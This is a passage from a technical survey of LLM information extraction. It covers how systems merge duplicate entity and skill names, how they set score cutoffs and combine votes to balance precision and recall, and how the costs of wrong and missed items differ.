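| machine learning | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | keep |
| utilise machine learning | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | drop |
| Python (computer programming) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | keep |

"Utilise machine learning" matches the sentence well, but the filter removes it because another label matches its two best words more closely. The rule needs neither a list of synonyms nor a similarity threshold. However, it can keep duplicates or remove genuine skills. If the sentence began with "Using", the longer label might match that word best, and the filter would keep both labels. If an advertisement asked for a "full-stack developer", front-end and back-end development would match the same words, and the filter could remove one of them even though both are genuine skills.

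Decorte and colleagues tested the filter on the 55 development advertisements in Skill-XL. Redundancy fell from 27.3% to 13.5%, and F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.439. They used the best cutoff for each version, 0.53 without the filter and 0.48 with it.

F1 rose even though removing duplicates tends to lower precision on Skill-XL, where every duplicate counts as a correct label. The filter may also have removed unsupported labels that were second best on every word, and the lower cutoff may have let in skills that the model had previously missed. Decorte and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, so it is impossible to tell how much either effect contributed. The comparison also uses the same advertisements to choose the cutoffs and measure the results, and there is no unfiltered result for the test advertisements.

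ConTeXT-match returned only "cloud technologies" for a sentence that also named front-end and back-end work, more likely because of the cutoff than the filter. If a front-end label had scored above the cutoff, it would probably have been the best match for the word "front-end", and the filter would have kept it.

ConTeXT-match works on one sentence at a time, so the filter never compares labels from different sentences. The advertisement that mentions data modelling twice could still get two names for it.

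### Merging names across passages and documents

The simplest method is to normalize the strings. Mirhosseini and colleagues convert technology names to lowercase and delete exact duplicates. When a paper yields both an acronym and its full form, they keep the shorter one. This merges "Virtual Reality" with "VR" but misses synonyms that aren't an acronym and its full form. It can also merge different things that share a name, such as machine learning and the programming language ML.

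Embeddings can find synonyms with different spellings, but someone has to decide how similar two names must be to count as duplicates. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. Names with a cosine similarity of at least 0.88 qualify for merging if their normalized forms also agree, and names above 0.95 qualify even if they don't. The system then compares short summaries of the two entities and can reject the merge if the summaries describe different things. According to the paper, neither kind of similarity proves that two names refer to the same entity.

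Zhang and Soh use embeddings only to find candidate matches, and a language model decides whether to merge them. In their system, EDC, a model first extracts triples from a sentence without a fixed list of relations, then writes a definition for each relation. It defines "participatedIn", for example, as the subject taking part in the event or mission given by the object. The system finds the five accepted relations with the most similar definitions, and the model either picks one to replace the new name in that sentence or answers "none of the above". If none fits, the system adds the new name to the accepted relations.

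One evaluation compared EDC with leaving the names unmerged and with CESI, an earlier method that clusters embeddings without querying an LLM. All three started from the triples that GPT-3.5 had extracted. Two annotators, who did not know how the systems worked, judged whether the resulting triples were reasonable given the text.

| Dataset | Method | Relation names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
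| WebNLG | no merging | 529 | 0.982 |
| WebNLG | CESI | 280 | 0.724 |
| WebNLG | EDC | 200 | 0.956 |
| REBEL | no merging | 667 | 0.903 |
| REBEL | CESI | 307 | 0.504 |
| REBEL | EDC | 225 | 0.867 |
| Wiki-NRE | no merging | 204 | 0.909 |
| Wiki-NRE | CESI | 114 | 0.753 |
| Wiki-NRE | EDC | 106 | 0.898 |

Merging can turn correct extractions into false statements. On WebNLG, EDC removed 62% of the relation names and made about 26 more triples per 1,000 wrong. CESI removed fewer names and made 258 more per 1,000 wrong. It had merged "date of birth", "place of birth", "place of death" and "cause of death" with "date of death", and used "date of death" as the name for all of them. One of Zhang and Soh's example texts says that the astronaut Alan Shepard was born on November 18, 1923. After such a merge, the database would list that day as his date of death.

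EDC's advantage over CESI is large and consistent, but it may come from the written definitions as much as from the model's decision, because CESI has neither. EDC can also cause omissions, because when it has to use an existing list of relations, it discards every triple whose relation has no equivalent in the list.

Duplicates can sometimes be prevented before extraction. Zhang and Soh used a program to identify which expressions in long documents refer to the same person or thing, and split the documents into sentences. F1 on Re-DocRED rose from 0.132 to 0.234, but they made both changes together, so the effect of each is unclear. Merging entity names after extraction made much less difference on REBEL, where F1 rose from 0.516 to 0.520. REBEL's texts are short and probably seldom use two names for one entity.

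### Letting a model form the groups

*KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model to find candidate duplicates as well as to confirm them. The first version of the system converts all names to lowercase and gives GPT-4o the entire list. GPT-4o proposes one group of names with the same meaning, and a second call accepts or rejects it. The system removes an accepted group from the list, labels it and asks for another. After several failures in a row, it checks in batches whether any remaining names belong to an existing group, again with a second call to confirm.

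To test KGGen, Mo and colleagues had a language model write 100 articles of about 1,000 words each and extract 15 facts from each article, which they checked by hand. KGGen, Microsoft's GraphRAG and OpenIE, an older program that uses no large language model, then turned the articles into knowledge graphs. For each fact, a program retrieved the most similar entities in a graph and everything within two links of them, and a language model judged whether the fact followed from this material. On average, KGGen's graphs contained 66% of the facts, compared with 48% for GraphRAG and 30% for OpenIE.

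This tests the recall of the whole system. It does not penalize duplicates or unsupported triples, and it does not compare KGGen with and without merging, so a better extractor could explain the entire difference. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little. In one example, they treat "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses" as equivalent, which is reasonable in ordinary prose. In software security, however, a weakness is a general type of flaw and a vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product, so the same merge would damage a database of cyberattacks.

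*Less is More* (2025) tests the effect on later use more directly. It merged duplicate entities and filtered out wrong relations in graphs produced by language models, which removed 40% of the entities and relations. Four systems that answer questions from such graphs all improved. Much of the improvement may have come from the filtering, but the result shows that a graph can become more useful after losing a large part of its contents.

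Comparing every name with every other name is impractical at a larger scale. Hu and colleagues built a knowledge graph of 38.4 million triples by asking GPT-5.1 for facts rather than extracting them from documents, but the merging problem is the same. Every entity has an identifier, a short description and a list of alternative names. For each new name, an embedding search finds the five most similar entities. GPT-5-mini then reads their descriptions and the triple containing the new name, and chooses one of the five, "none of the above" or "unsure".

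When a name is ambiguous, the triple can help identify the entity. If the graph contains "Munich" with the description "capital of Bavaria", and a new triple gives "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, GPT-5-mini can identify the second Munich as a film. Merging by spelling alone would have combined the two. For very common names, such as "Faculty of Law", which occurs over 300 times, the system searches again among entities with exactly that name and compares their descriptions.

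To avoid creating duplicates when it processes names in parallel, the system groups similar names that are awaiting a decision and usually handles only the oldest in each group. The others wait until the oldest is in the graph. The system merged 2,316,275 names into 1,592,185 entities, while keeping apart 131,990 entities that share a name with another. The whole project took 70 days and cost $6,992 in model fees, so using a model to check even millions of names is affordable.

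### When a merge removes a real item

Suppose an advertisement asks for Java and JavaScript, two unrelated programming languages. A system returns "Java", "JavaScript" and "JS", which is short for JavaScript. The table shows three ways to handle the list, with duplicates counted as errors.

| Final list | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, JavaScript, JS | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Java, JavaScript | 1 | 1 | 1 |
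| JavaScript | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Merging all three names gives a lower F1 than merging none. It also does more practical harm, because a reader can easily ignore the extra name in the first list but can't tell from the third that the employer wants Java.

Official synonym lists are not always reliable either. When Decorte and colleagues trained ConTeXT-match on ESCO's synonyms, its RP@5 on technical sentences fell from 81.5 to 75.6. They suspect that inaccurate entries caused the drop, such as "Live Script" as a synonym for "JavaScript". (LiveScript was an early name for JavaScript but is now also the name of a separate language.) On the other set of sentences, which had fewer technical skills, the synonyms made no significant difference.

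Merging a general skill with a specific one is a subtler error. *An Agentic Hybrid Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approach to Knowledge Graph Generation* (Jouffroy, Jouanneau and Palyart, 2026) describes a system for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. The system groups the skills that freelancers enter in five languages by matching them to entries in Wikidata, a public database. It first puts "Gestion de projet web", French for web project management, in the group "Project Management", because Wikidata has no closer entry. In a second check, the model rejects this match because the skill is a specialization, and suggests the name "Web Project Management". The system can later add "Web PM" to this new group.

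The name kept in a merge affects how accurate the record is. If an advertisement asks for web project management and the record says "project management", the record is true but less precise. If the names are reversed, the record contains a requirement that the employer never stated. This requirement is an unsupported item, even if the model made no mistake in reading the advertisement.

The Malt system reduced 27,743 entries to 13,298 skills. It left out another 8,294 entries as noise or non-skills. But "not a skill" was the reason for only 13.7% of rejections, while low scores accounted for 31.9% and missing Wikidata entries for 11.4%. Some rejected entries were therefore probably real skills.

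A system can limit the damage from wrong merges by keeping the original names. The graph of Indian texts has an optional step that links matching entities from different books with a "same as" relation instead of merging them, so anyone who finds a mistake can delete the link. However, merging repeated relations in the same graph can overwrite the details of earlier mentions, leaving an incomplete record of the extractions.

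### Measuring wrong merges

The most direct method is to check a sample of merges by hand. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases where the system had matched a name to an entity with the same name, and 98 were correct. Where the names differed, 91 of 100 were correct, though with a sample of this size the true share could be from about 84% to 95%. They drew these cases from the triples, so common entities appear more often than rare ones, and accuracy may differ for rare names. They also checked 100 pairs of entities that share a name but have separate identifiers, and all were different entities.

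Jouffroy and colleagues report that reviewers removed an average of between 0.01 and 0.06 skills from each group. The average group has only about two names, so the higher figure means that roughly 3% of names were in the wrong group. The first matching step was less accurate. Experts agreed with 84.9% of its matches to Wikidata, and later checks have to correct the rest. Jouffroy and colleagues have not yet tested the final step, which merges groups from different batches.

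Zhang and Soh compared precision before and after merging, which shows how much the merges harm the data. However, a bad merge of two rare relations may barely change precision, because few triples contain them.

If people have already grouped the names, a program can compare the system's groups with theirs, pair by pair. Pairwise precision is the share of the system's merged pairs that belong together, and pairwise recall is the share of all pairs that belong together that the system merged. A system that puts "Java", "JavaScript" and "JS" into one group merges three pairs, of which only "JavaScript" and "JS" belong together, so its pairwise precision is 0.33 and its pairwise recall is 1. Large groups dominate these scores. For example, one wrong link between a group of ten spellings of Java and a group of ten spellings of JavaScript creates 100 wrong pairs.

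Duplicates that a system failed to merge are harder to count, because any pair of entities could be one. The 1.6 million entities in Hu and colleagues' graph form over a trillion pairs, almost all of them pairs of obviously different entities. An evaluator could check only pairs with similar names or descriptions, but this would miss the duplicates that the system's own search is also most likely to miss.

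## Choosing how many items to keep

After checking items and merging duplicates, a system still has to choose how many to keep. Most systems could return more candidates than they do, and the extra ones usually include a few correct items among many wrong ones. If each candidate has a score, the developer can set a cutoff and discard everything below it. Lowering the cutoff only adds items, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

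Many systems return a fixed number of items, K. Suppose one job advertisement asks for 2 skills and another for 12, and a system ranks every correct skill above every wrong one. If K is 5, precision on the first advertisement can't exceed 0.40, and recall on the second can't exceed 0.42. A score cutoff could return 2 skills for the first and 12 for the second, but only if scores are comparable between the two.

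Precision and recall at every cutoff form a precision-recall curve. Changing the cutoff moves the system to another point on its curve. A better model or scoring method produces a new curve, with higher precision at the same recall. In *ONE2SET + Large Language Model*, which introduced the keep-or-discard selector, all five keyphrase models gained recall and lost precision as they returned more phrases.

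*AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations* (2026) illustrates both kinds of change. A program that searched papers for text patterns had a precision of about 22% and a recall of about 67%. A stricter cutoff raised precision to 50% but lowered recall to 50%. A language model's high-confidence records reached about 65% precision and 74% recall, better on both measures than the stricter cutoff. These estimates are rough, because different rows of the results imply totals of anywhere from 22 to 53 correct records.

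### The cutoff that maximizes F1

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A more general score, F-beta, lets the evaluator choose the weight:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1 this is F1. A larger β favours recall and a smaller one favours precision. Common choices are 2 and 0.5.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if the scores are calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Scores are calibrated when they match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are correct.

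Suppose a system has five candidates whose probabilities of being correct are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected number of correct items is the sum, 2.4. If the system keeps the top three, the expected number of correct items among them is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0. With three items returned and 2.4 expected in the answer key, F1 is about 2 × 2.0 / (3 + 2.4), or 0.74.

| Items kept | Expected correct | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
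|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Adding an item raises F1 only if its probability of being correct is more than half the current F1. The best F1 is 0.74, so the cutoff is about 0.37, which keeps the item at 0.4 and drops the one at 0.3. The same arithmetic gives the break-even point for removing items after a check.

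For Fβ, the same reasoning gives a cutoff equal to the best Fβ score divided by (1 + β²). With β = 2, the cutoff is 0.85 / 5, or 0.17, and the system keeps four items. With β = 0.5, it is 0.77 / 1.25, or 0.62, and the system keeps two.

The calculation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the candidates include every correct item. If the system did not propose some correct items, the best F1 and the cutoff are both lower. The calculation also divides one expected count by another, which is accurate for a large batch but not for a single short list. For these five items alone, if they are independent, the exact average F1 is 0.72 whether the system keeps two or three.

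Maximizing F1 can also encourage over-generation. The best cutoff is half the best achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5, and the system may return items that are more likely to be wrong than right, like the one at 0.4. The cutoff also depends on the other candidates in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the system should return an item with a probability of 0.1 if it is the best in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 0.67, so the cutoff is about 0.33 and the system should drop the same item.

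If the scores carry no information, returning every item maximizes F1. Lipton and colleagues examined this problem in tagging medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. When a system has no useful evidence about a rare label, maximizing the average F1 per label makes it assign that label very often. An extraction system tuned this way could over-generate the items it has the least evidence for.

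Developers don't need calibrated probabilities if they have labelled examples. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a score only has to rank items by their true probability. Developers can then try different cutoffs on the examples and keep the best one, as Decorte and colleagues did for ConTeXT-match.

### Where the scores come from

Unlike a tagger or a search system, a generative model outputs only text, without a score for each item. One way to get a score is to ask a model how confident it is. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), a model receives the original request and the extracted record, explains why each value might be wrong, and then scores that value from 0 to 100. Another version of the prompt uses five ratings, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".

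Token probabilities are another source. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, combine the probabilities of an item's *m* tokens into their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

If an item's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, its geometric mean score is 0.79. The ordinary average is 0.83, so the geometric mean is more sensitive to a single low-probability token.

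These probabilities depend on the wording as well as the facts. A model that is equally likely to write "van driving" and "driving a van" may give each a probability near 0.5, although both are correct. It may also give a probability near 1 to a diagnosis copied from the wrong patient. In the study of Argentine judgments described earlier, no threshold on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

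A system can also extract items from the same text several times and count how many runs produce each item. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it takes several times as much computation.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared these three scores on 267 invoice fields that GPT-4o had extracted, about 73% of them correctly. It measured how likely a randomly chosen correct field was to score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.692 for stated confidence, 0.705 for average token probability and 0.744 for agreement between five samples. Only about 70 fields were wrong, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. With a cutoff score of 0.5, all three methods accepted almost every field.

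A classifier trained on more detailed statistics of the token probabilities scored 0.880, so simple averaging seems to lose much of the useful information. Kumar's full system, which also takes into account how legible the scanned page is and compares two readings of it, scored 0.928. In the first reading, the model fills in every field of a form, and in the second it lists whatever values it finds. A value that appears only in the first reading is suspect because the model may have made it up to fill the field. But the system needed 1,072 labelled fields for training, and Kumar works for Perfios, a software company.

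A score can rank items well and still be badly calibrated. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight datasets, including three for named-entity recognition. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while actual error ranged from 3% to 80%. If nearly every item has a score above 0.74, a cutoff of 0.37 removes almost none of them, even if most are wrong.

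### Counting how often an item appears

*METAKP* (Wu, Shen and Chang, 2024) used repeated sampling to shorten lists that were far too long. The task was to find a document's keyphrases in a given category. The answer key has only about 1.3 keyphrases per category, but the language models listed nearly every related entity in the document. Most of these entities were probably real and on topic, so checking them against the text would not have removed them.

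Wu and colleagues guessed that a model would mention the important phrases more often and earlier in its answer. They sampled ten answers for each document and category, and scored every phrase:

score = (share of answers that contain the phrase) × 1 / (average position in those answers).

The system then keeps the phrases with a score of at least 0.3. A phrase that comes first in eight of the ten answers scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A phrase that appears in all ten but always in fourth place scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the system drops it.

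The method raised average F1 from 0.492 to 0.548 for GPT-4o and from 0.454 to 0.519 for GPT-3.5, measured with a version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar meanings. It also did better than cutting each answer off after a fixed number of phrases. Taking more than two samples helped only slightly, and any of several cutoffs between 0.25 and 0.45 could give the best results.

Both models are old. The method also suits short lists better than long ones. A cutoff of 0.3 removes any phrase whose average position is lower than about third, which would exclude most of the correct items for an advertisement with 12 skills.

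### Union or majority

The samples can also be combined into a longer list by taking their union, which contains every item that appears in at least one answer. A majority vote keeps only items that appear in more than half. Suppose the advertisement states one skill and only implies another. A model returns the stated skill in 70% of its answers, the implied skill in 30%, and a particular unsupported skill in 20%. The table shows how likely each skill is to enter the final list, assuming the answers are independent.

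| Skill | One answer | Union of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| stated | 70% | over 99% | 84% |
| implied | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| unsupported | 20% | 67% | 6% |

A majority vote keeps more of the stated skills than a single answer does, and fewer of the unsupported ones. But it nearly halves the chance of keeping an implied skill, because the model finds it in fewer than half of its answers. The union of the answers keeps most of the implied skills, but also most of the unsupported ones.

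Voting on individual entities dates back at least to *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (2023), which kept the entities that appeared in more than half of the answers. *ReverseNER* (2024) described counting entities across runs as giving up some recall for higher precision.

*Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* describes the winning system in a 2026 contest on extracting information about crop breeding. The system ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 180 times on each document, with three prompts and changing sets of examples, and kept items that appeared at least 91 times. On 100 test documents, the score for relations rose from 0.310 to 0.370, but the score for entities rose only from 0.735 to 0.746. The overall score rose and then fell as the minimum number of appearances increased. Using 45 answers per document gave most of the benefit,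 and the other 135 added very little.

Voting cannot remove an error that a model makes every time. If the model always infers diabetes from metformin, every run will list diabetes and the vote will keep it.

### Votes from different models

Different models may make more varied mistakes than one model run repeatedly. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight models extracted genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities from biomedical texts. The last two columns below are per 1,000 entities in the answer key and are calculated from the published precision and recall.

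| Rule | Precision | Recall | Missed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight models | 0.573 | 0.880 | 120 | 656 |
| At least two | 0.711 | 0.753 | 247 | 306 |
| At least four | 0.805 | 0.428 | 572 | 104 |
| All eight | 0.940 | 0.115 | 885 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.788 | 0.812 | 188 | 218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.827 | 0.629 | 371 | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 or Claude | 0.763 | 0.854 | 146 | 265 |

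GPT-5.5 alone had higher precision and recall than the rule requiring two votes, because the six other models were much weaker and their votes counted equally. Voting between models is therefore not always better than using the best model alone.

Phrases that every model picked out were still wrong in 6% of cases. Cao and colleagues explain that a phrase can stand out to all the models and still break the annotators' rules, for example about where a name ends. Some of these errors may therefore be harmless.

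They also trained a classifier, BioConCal, to score each candidate using the votes and features such as its length and whether it contains a digit. With a target precision of 0.95, counting votes found 12% of the entities in the answer key at an actual precision of 0.952, while BioConCal found 52% at 0.939. Recall more than quadrupled with almost no loss of precision, which is a large improvement in the precision-recall curve itself.

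The improvement depended on having labelled examples from the same datasets. When Cao and colleagues tested BioConCal on a dataset it had not trained on, it kept an average of 17% of the correct candidates, while counting votes kept 23%. Both methods missed the precision target, with 0.910 for BioConCal and 0.893 for counting votes. BioConCal still ranked the new candidates better overall, but the cutoff from the old datasets did not suit them.

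### Setting a maximum error rate

Some developers prefer to guarantee that at most, say, 10% of the accepted items are wrong. Conformal prediction and conformal risk control use labelled examples to choose a cutoff for this guarantee. In Shrestha and Kim's version, a program finds the lowest cutoff at which no more than 10% of the accepted examples are wrong, then applies it to new texts and sends everything below it to a person.

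They tested this on chest X-ray reports, with doctors' annotations as the answer key.

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Precision with almost everything accepted | 0.802 | 0.849 |
| Share of items rejected | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Precision after rejection | 0.876 | 0.870 |
| Share of correct items kept | 44.5% | 82.4% |

Neither model reached the target precision of 0.90. The method leaves no margin for chance differences between the examples and the new texts, which may explain the shortfall. GPT-4.1 also lost more than half of its correct items, while its precision rose by seven points. When the limit on wrong items was 5%, the program rejected everything from both models.

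Kotte gives a formula for the least that any such method must reject. If a share μ of the items is wrong and the limit is α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. This minimum assumes a perfect score, so that the system withholds only wrong items. For GPT-4.1, μ is 0.198 and α is 0.10, which gives 11%. The system actually rejected 59%, mainly because the model's confidence was such a poor guide to which items were wrong. For Llama the minimum is 6%, against an actual 20%. A developer can do this calculation before building anything, and if the minimum is already too high, only a better extractor will help.

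On drug labels, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's items were correct, and Shrestha and Kim found the model mostly underconfident, whereas it was overconfident on the X-ray reports. They conclude that calibration depends on the type of document. The difference may also be partly due to the scoring, which was much stricter for the X-ray reports. An item from those reports had to match the doctors' wording and category exactly, while for drug labels GPT-5-mini judged whether the label supported each item.

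An overall error rate can be low even when one category has many errors. The error rate for the drug labels as a whole was well within a 5% limit, but only 74.3% of the items in the section on use in children were correct. When the program used a separate cutoff for each section, it rejected all the items on use in children.

A guaranteed error rate also holds only for texts similar to the labelled examples used to set the cutoff. Kotte applied cutoffs set on one dataset to another where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The error rate among the kept items exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests.

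### Different models, different balances

If a system gives no scores, developers can still change the balance between precision and recall by choosing another model or prompt. In *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026) had four small models extract tumour size and three markers that guide treatment from 532 breast cancer pathology reports.

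| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.8% | 85.6% |

These overall results show no trade-off between precision and recall, although Jain and colleagues describe one. The models rank in the same order on both measures, so choosing Gemini over GPT-4o mini improves both. The models gave categories without probabilities, so it was not possible to draw a curve for each model.

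The study also used the extracted markers to identify triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type that lacks all three. GPT-4o mini was not the best model overall, but it did best at this task when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. It found 45 of the 53 cases and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 479 patients, for a precision of 96% and a recall of 85%.

In *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models* (2026), two newer models showed a trade-off between precision and recall when identifying how documents about public health policy frame an issue. With the same prompt, GPT-5 had a precision of 79.8% and found 75.2% of the frames that a human coder had recorded, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a precision of 89.2% but found only 67.6%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differed in a similar way on the biomedical texts.

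Prompt wording also affects the trade-off. *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that stricter wording favours precision and more liberal wording favours recall. But a better prompt can also raise one while barely lowering the other. In *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, customized prompts for extracting data from medical studies raised recall by an average of 14.8% and lowered precision by only 0.8%.

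### What each kind of error costs

F1 treats a wrong item and an omission as equally bad, but their real costs depend on the use. Let W be the cost of returning a wrong item and M the cost of missing a correct one. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers sets a minimum confidence, and these two costs do the same. An item with probability *p* is worth returning if

*p* > W / (W + M).

Suppose a person reviews every candidate, and needs 10 seconds to reject a wrong one but five minutes of rereading to find a missed one. The cutoff is then 10 / 310, or about 0.03, and the reviewer should see all five candidates from the earlier example. If the items instead go straight into a database, and a false entry does four times as much harm as a missing one, the cutoff is 0.80 and only the candidate at 0.9 qualifies. Unlike the cutoff for F1, these cutoffs do not depend on the other candidates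 in the batch.

The same system can use both cutoffs, entering the most certain items automatically and sending the doubtful ones to a reviewer. Kumar proposes this for invoices, where 99.1% of the fields in the highest confidence band were correct. Cao and colleagues recommend using their scores only to decide what a reviewer should check first, because wrong entries in a biomedical database are hard to trace and reverse.

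Higher recall can still create too much work when a person checks the results. In the biomedical experiment, accepting candidates from all eight models instead of just GPT-5.5 and Claude would find 26 more entities per 1,000, but it would also give the reviewer 391 more wrong candidates, or 15 for every extra correct one. This might be reasonable when screening research for a medical review, where a missed study could change the conclusion. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) found that recall rose when either of two judges could include an abstract, while precision rose when both had to accept it.

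Precision is not always the priority when no one reviews the output. Extracted records can become training data for another model, which can learn from the gaps in them. Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber measured this effect in *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024). The hallucinations in the title occur when a language model writes a training text from a list of facts and adds one of its own, such as the population of New York. Because the list supplies the labels, a model that learns extraction from this example is trained on labels that omit a fact in the text.

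To imitate this, the researchers used datasets with incomplete labels. They trained one model on DocRED, which is known to be missing many labels, and another on Re-DocRED, the corrected version. In a more controlled test, they deleted 28% of the labels from a dataset of short texts.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, corrected labels | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| Documents, many gaps in the labels | 94.9% | 29.6% |
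| Short texts, full labels | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Short texts, 28% of labels deleted | 91.4% | 73.9% |

Recall fell by 39.2 percentage points on the documents and by 19.1 on the short texts. It fell by about as much when the researchers kept all the labels and added unlabelled text instead, so the smaller number of labels does not explain the drop. Extra facts of a kind the model was not supposed to extract had little effect.

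The experiment by Rogulsky and colleagues shows that training on incomplete records can produce a model that leaves out much of what it should extract. A very strict cutoff creates such records by removing correct items, and a model trained on them learns to treat the passages that held those items as having nothing to extract. The experiment did not test labels that contain invented facts, so it does not show how much unsupported items would harm a model.
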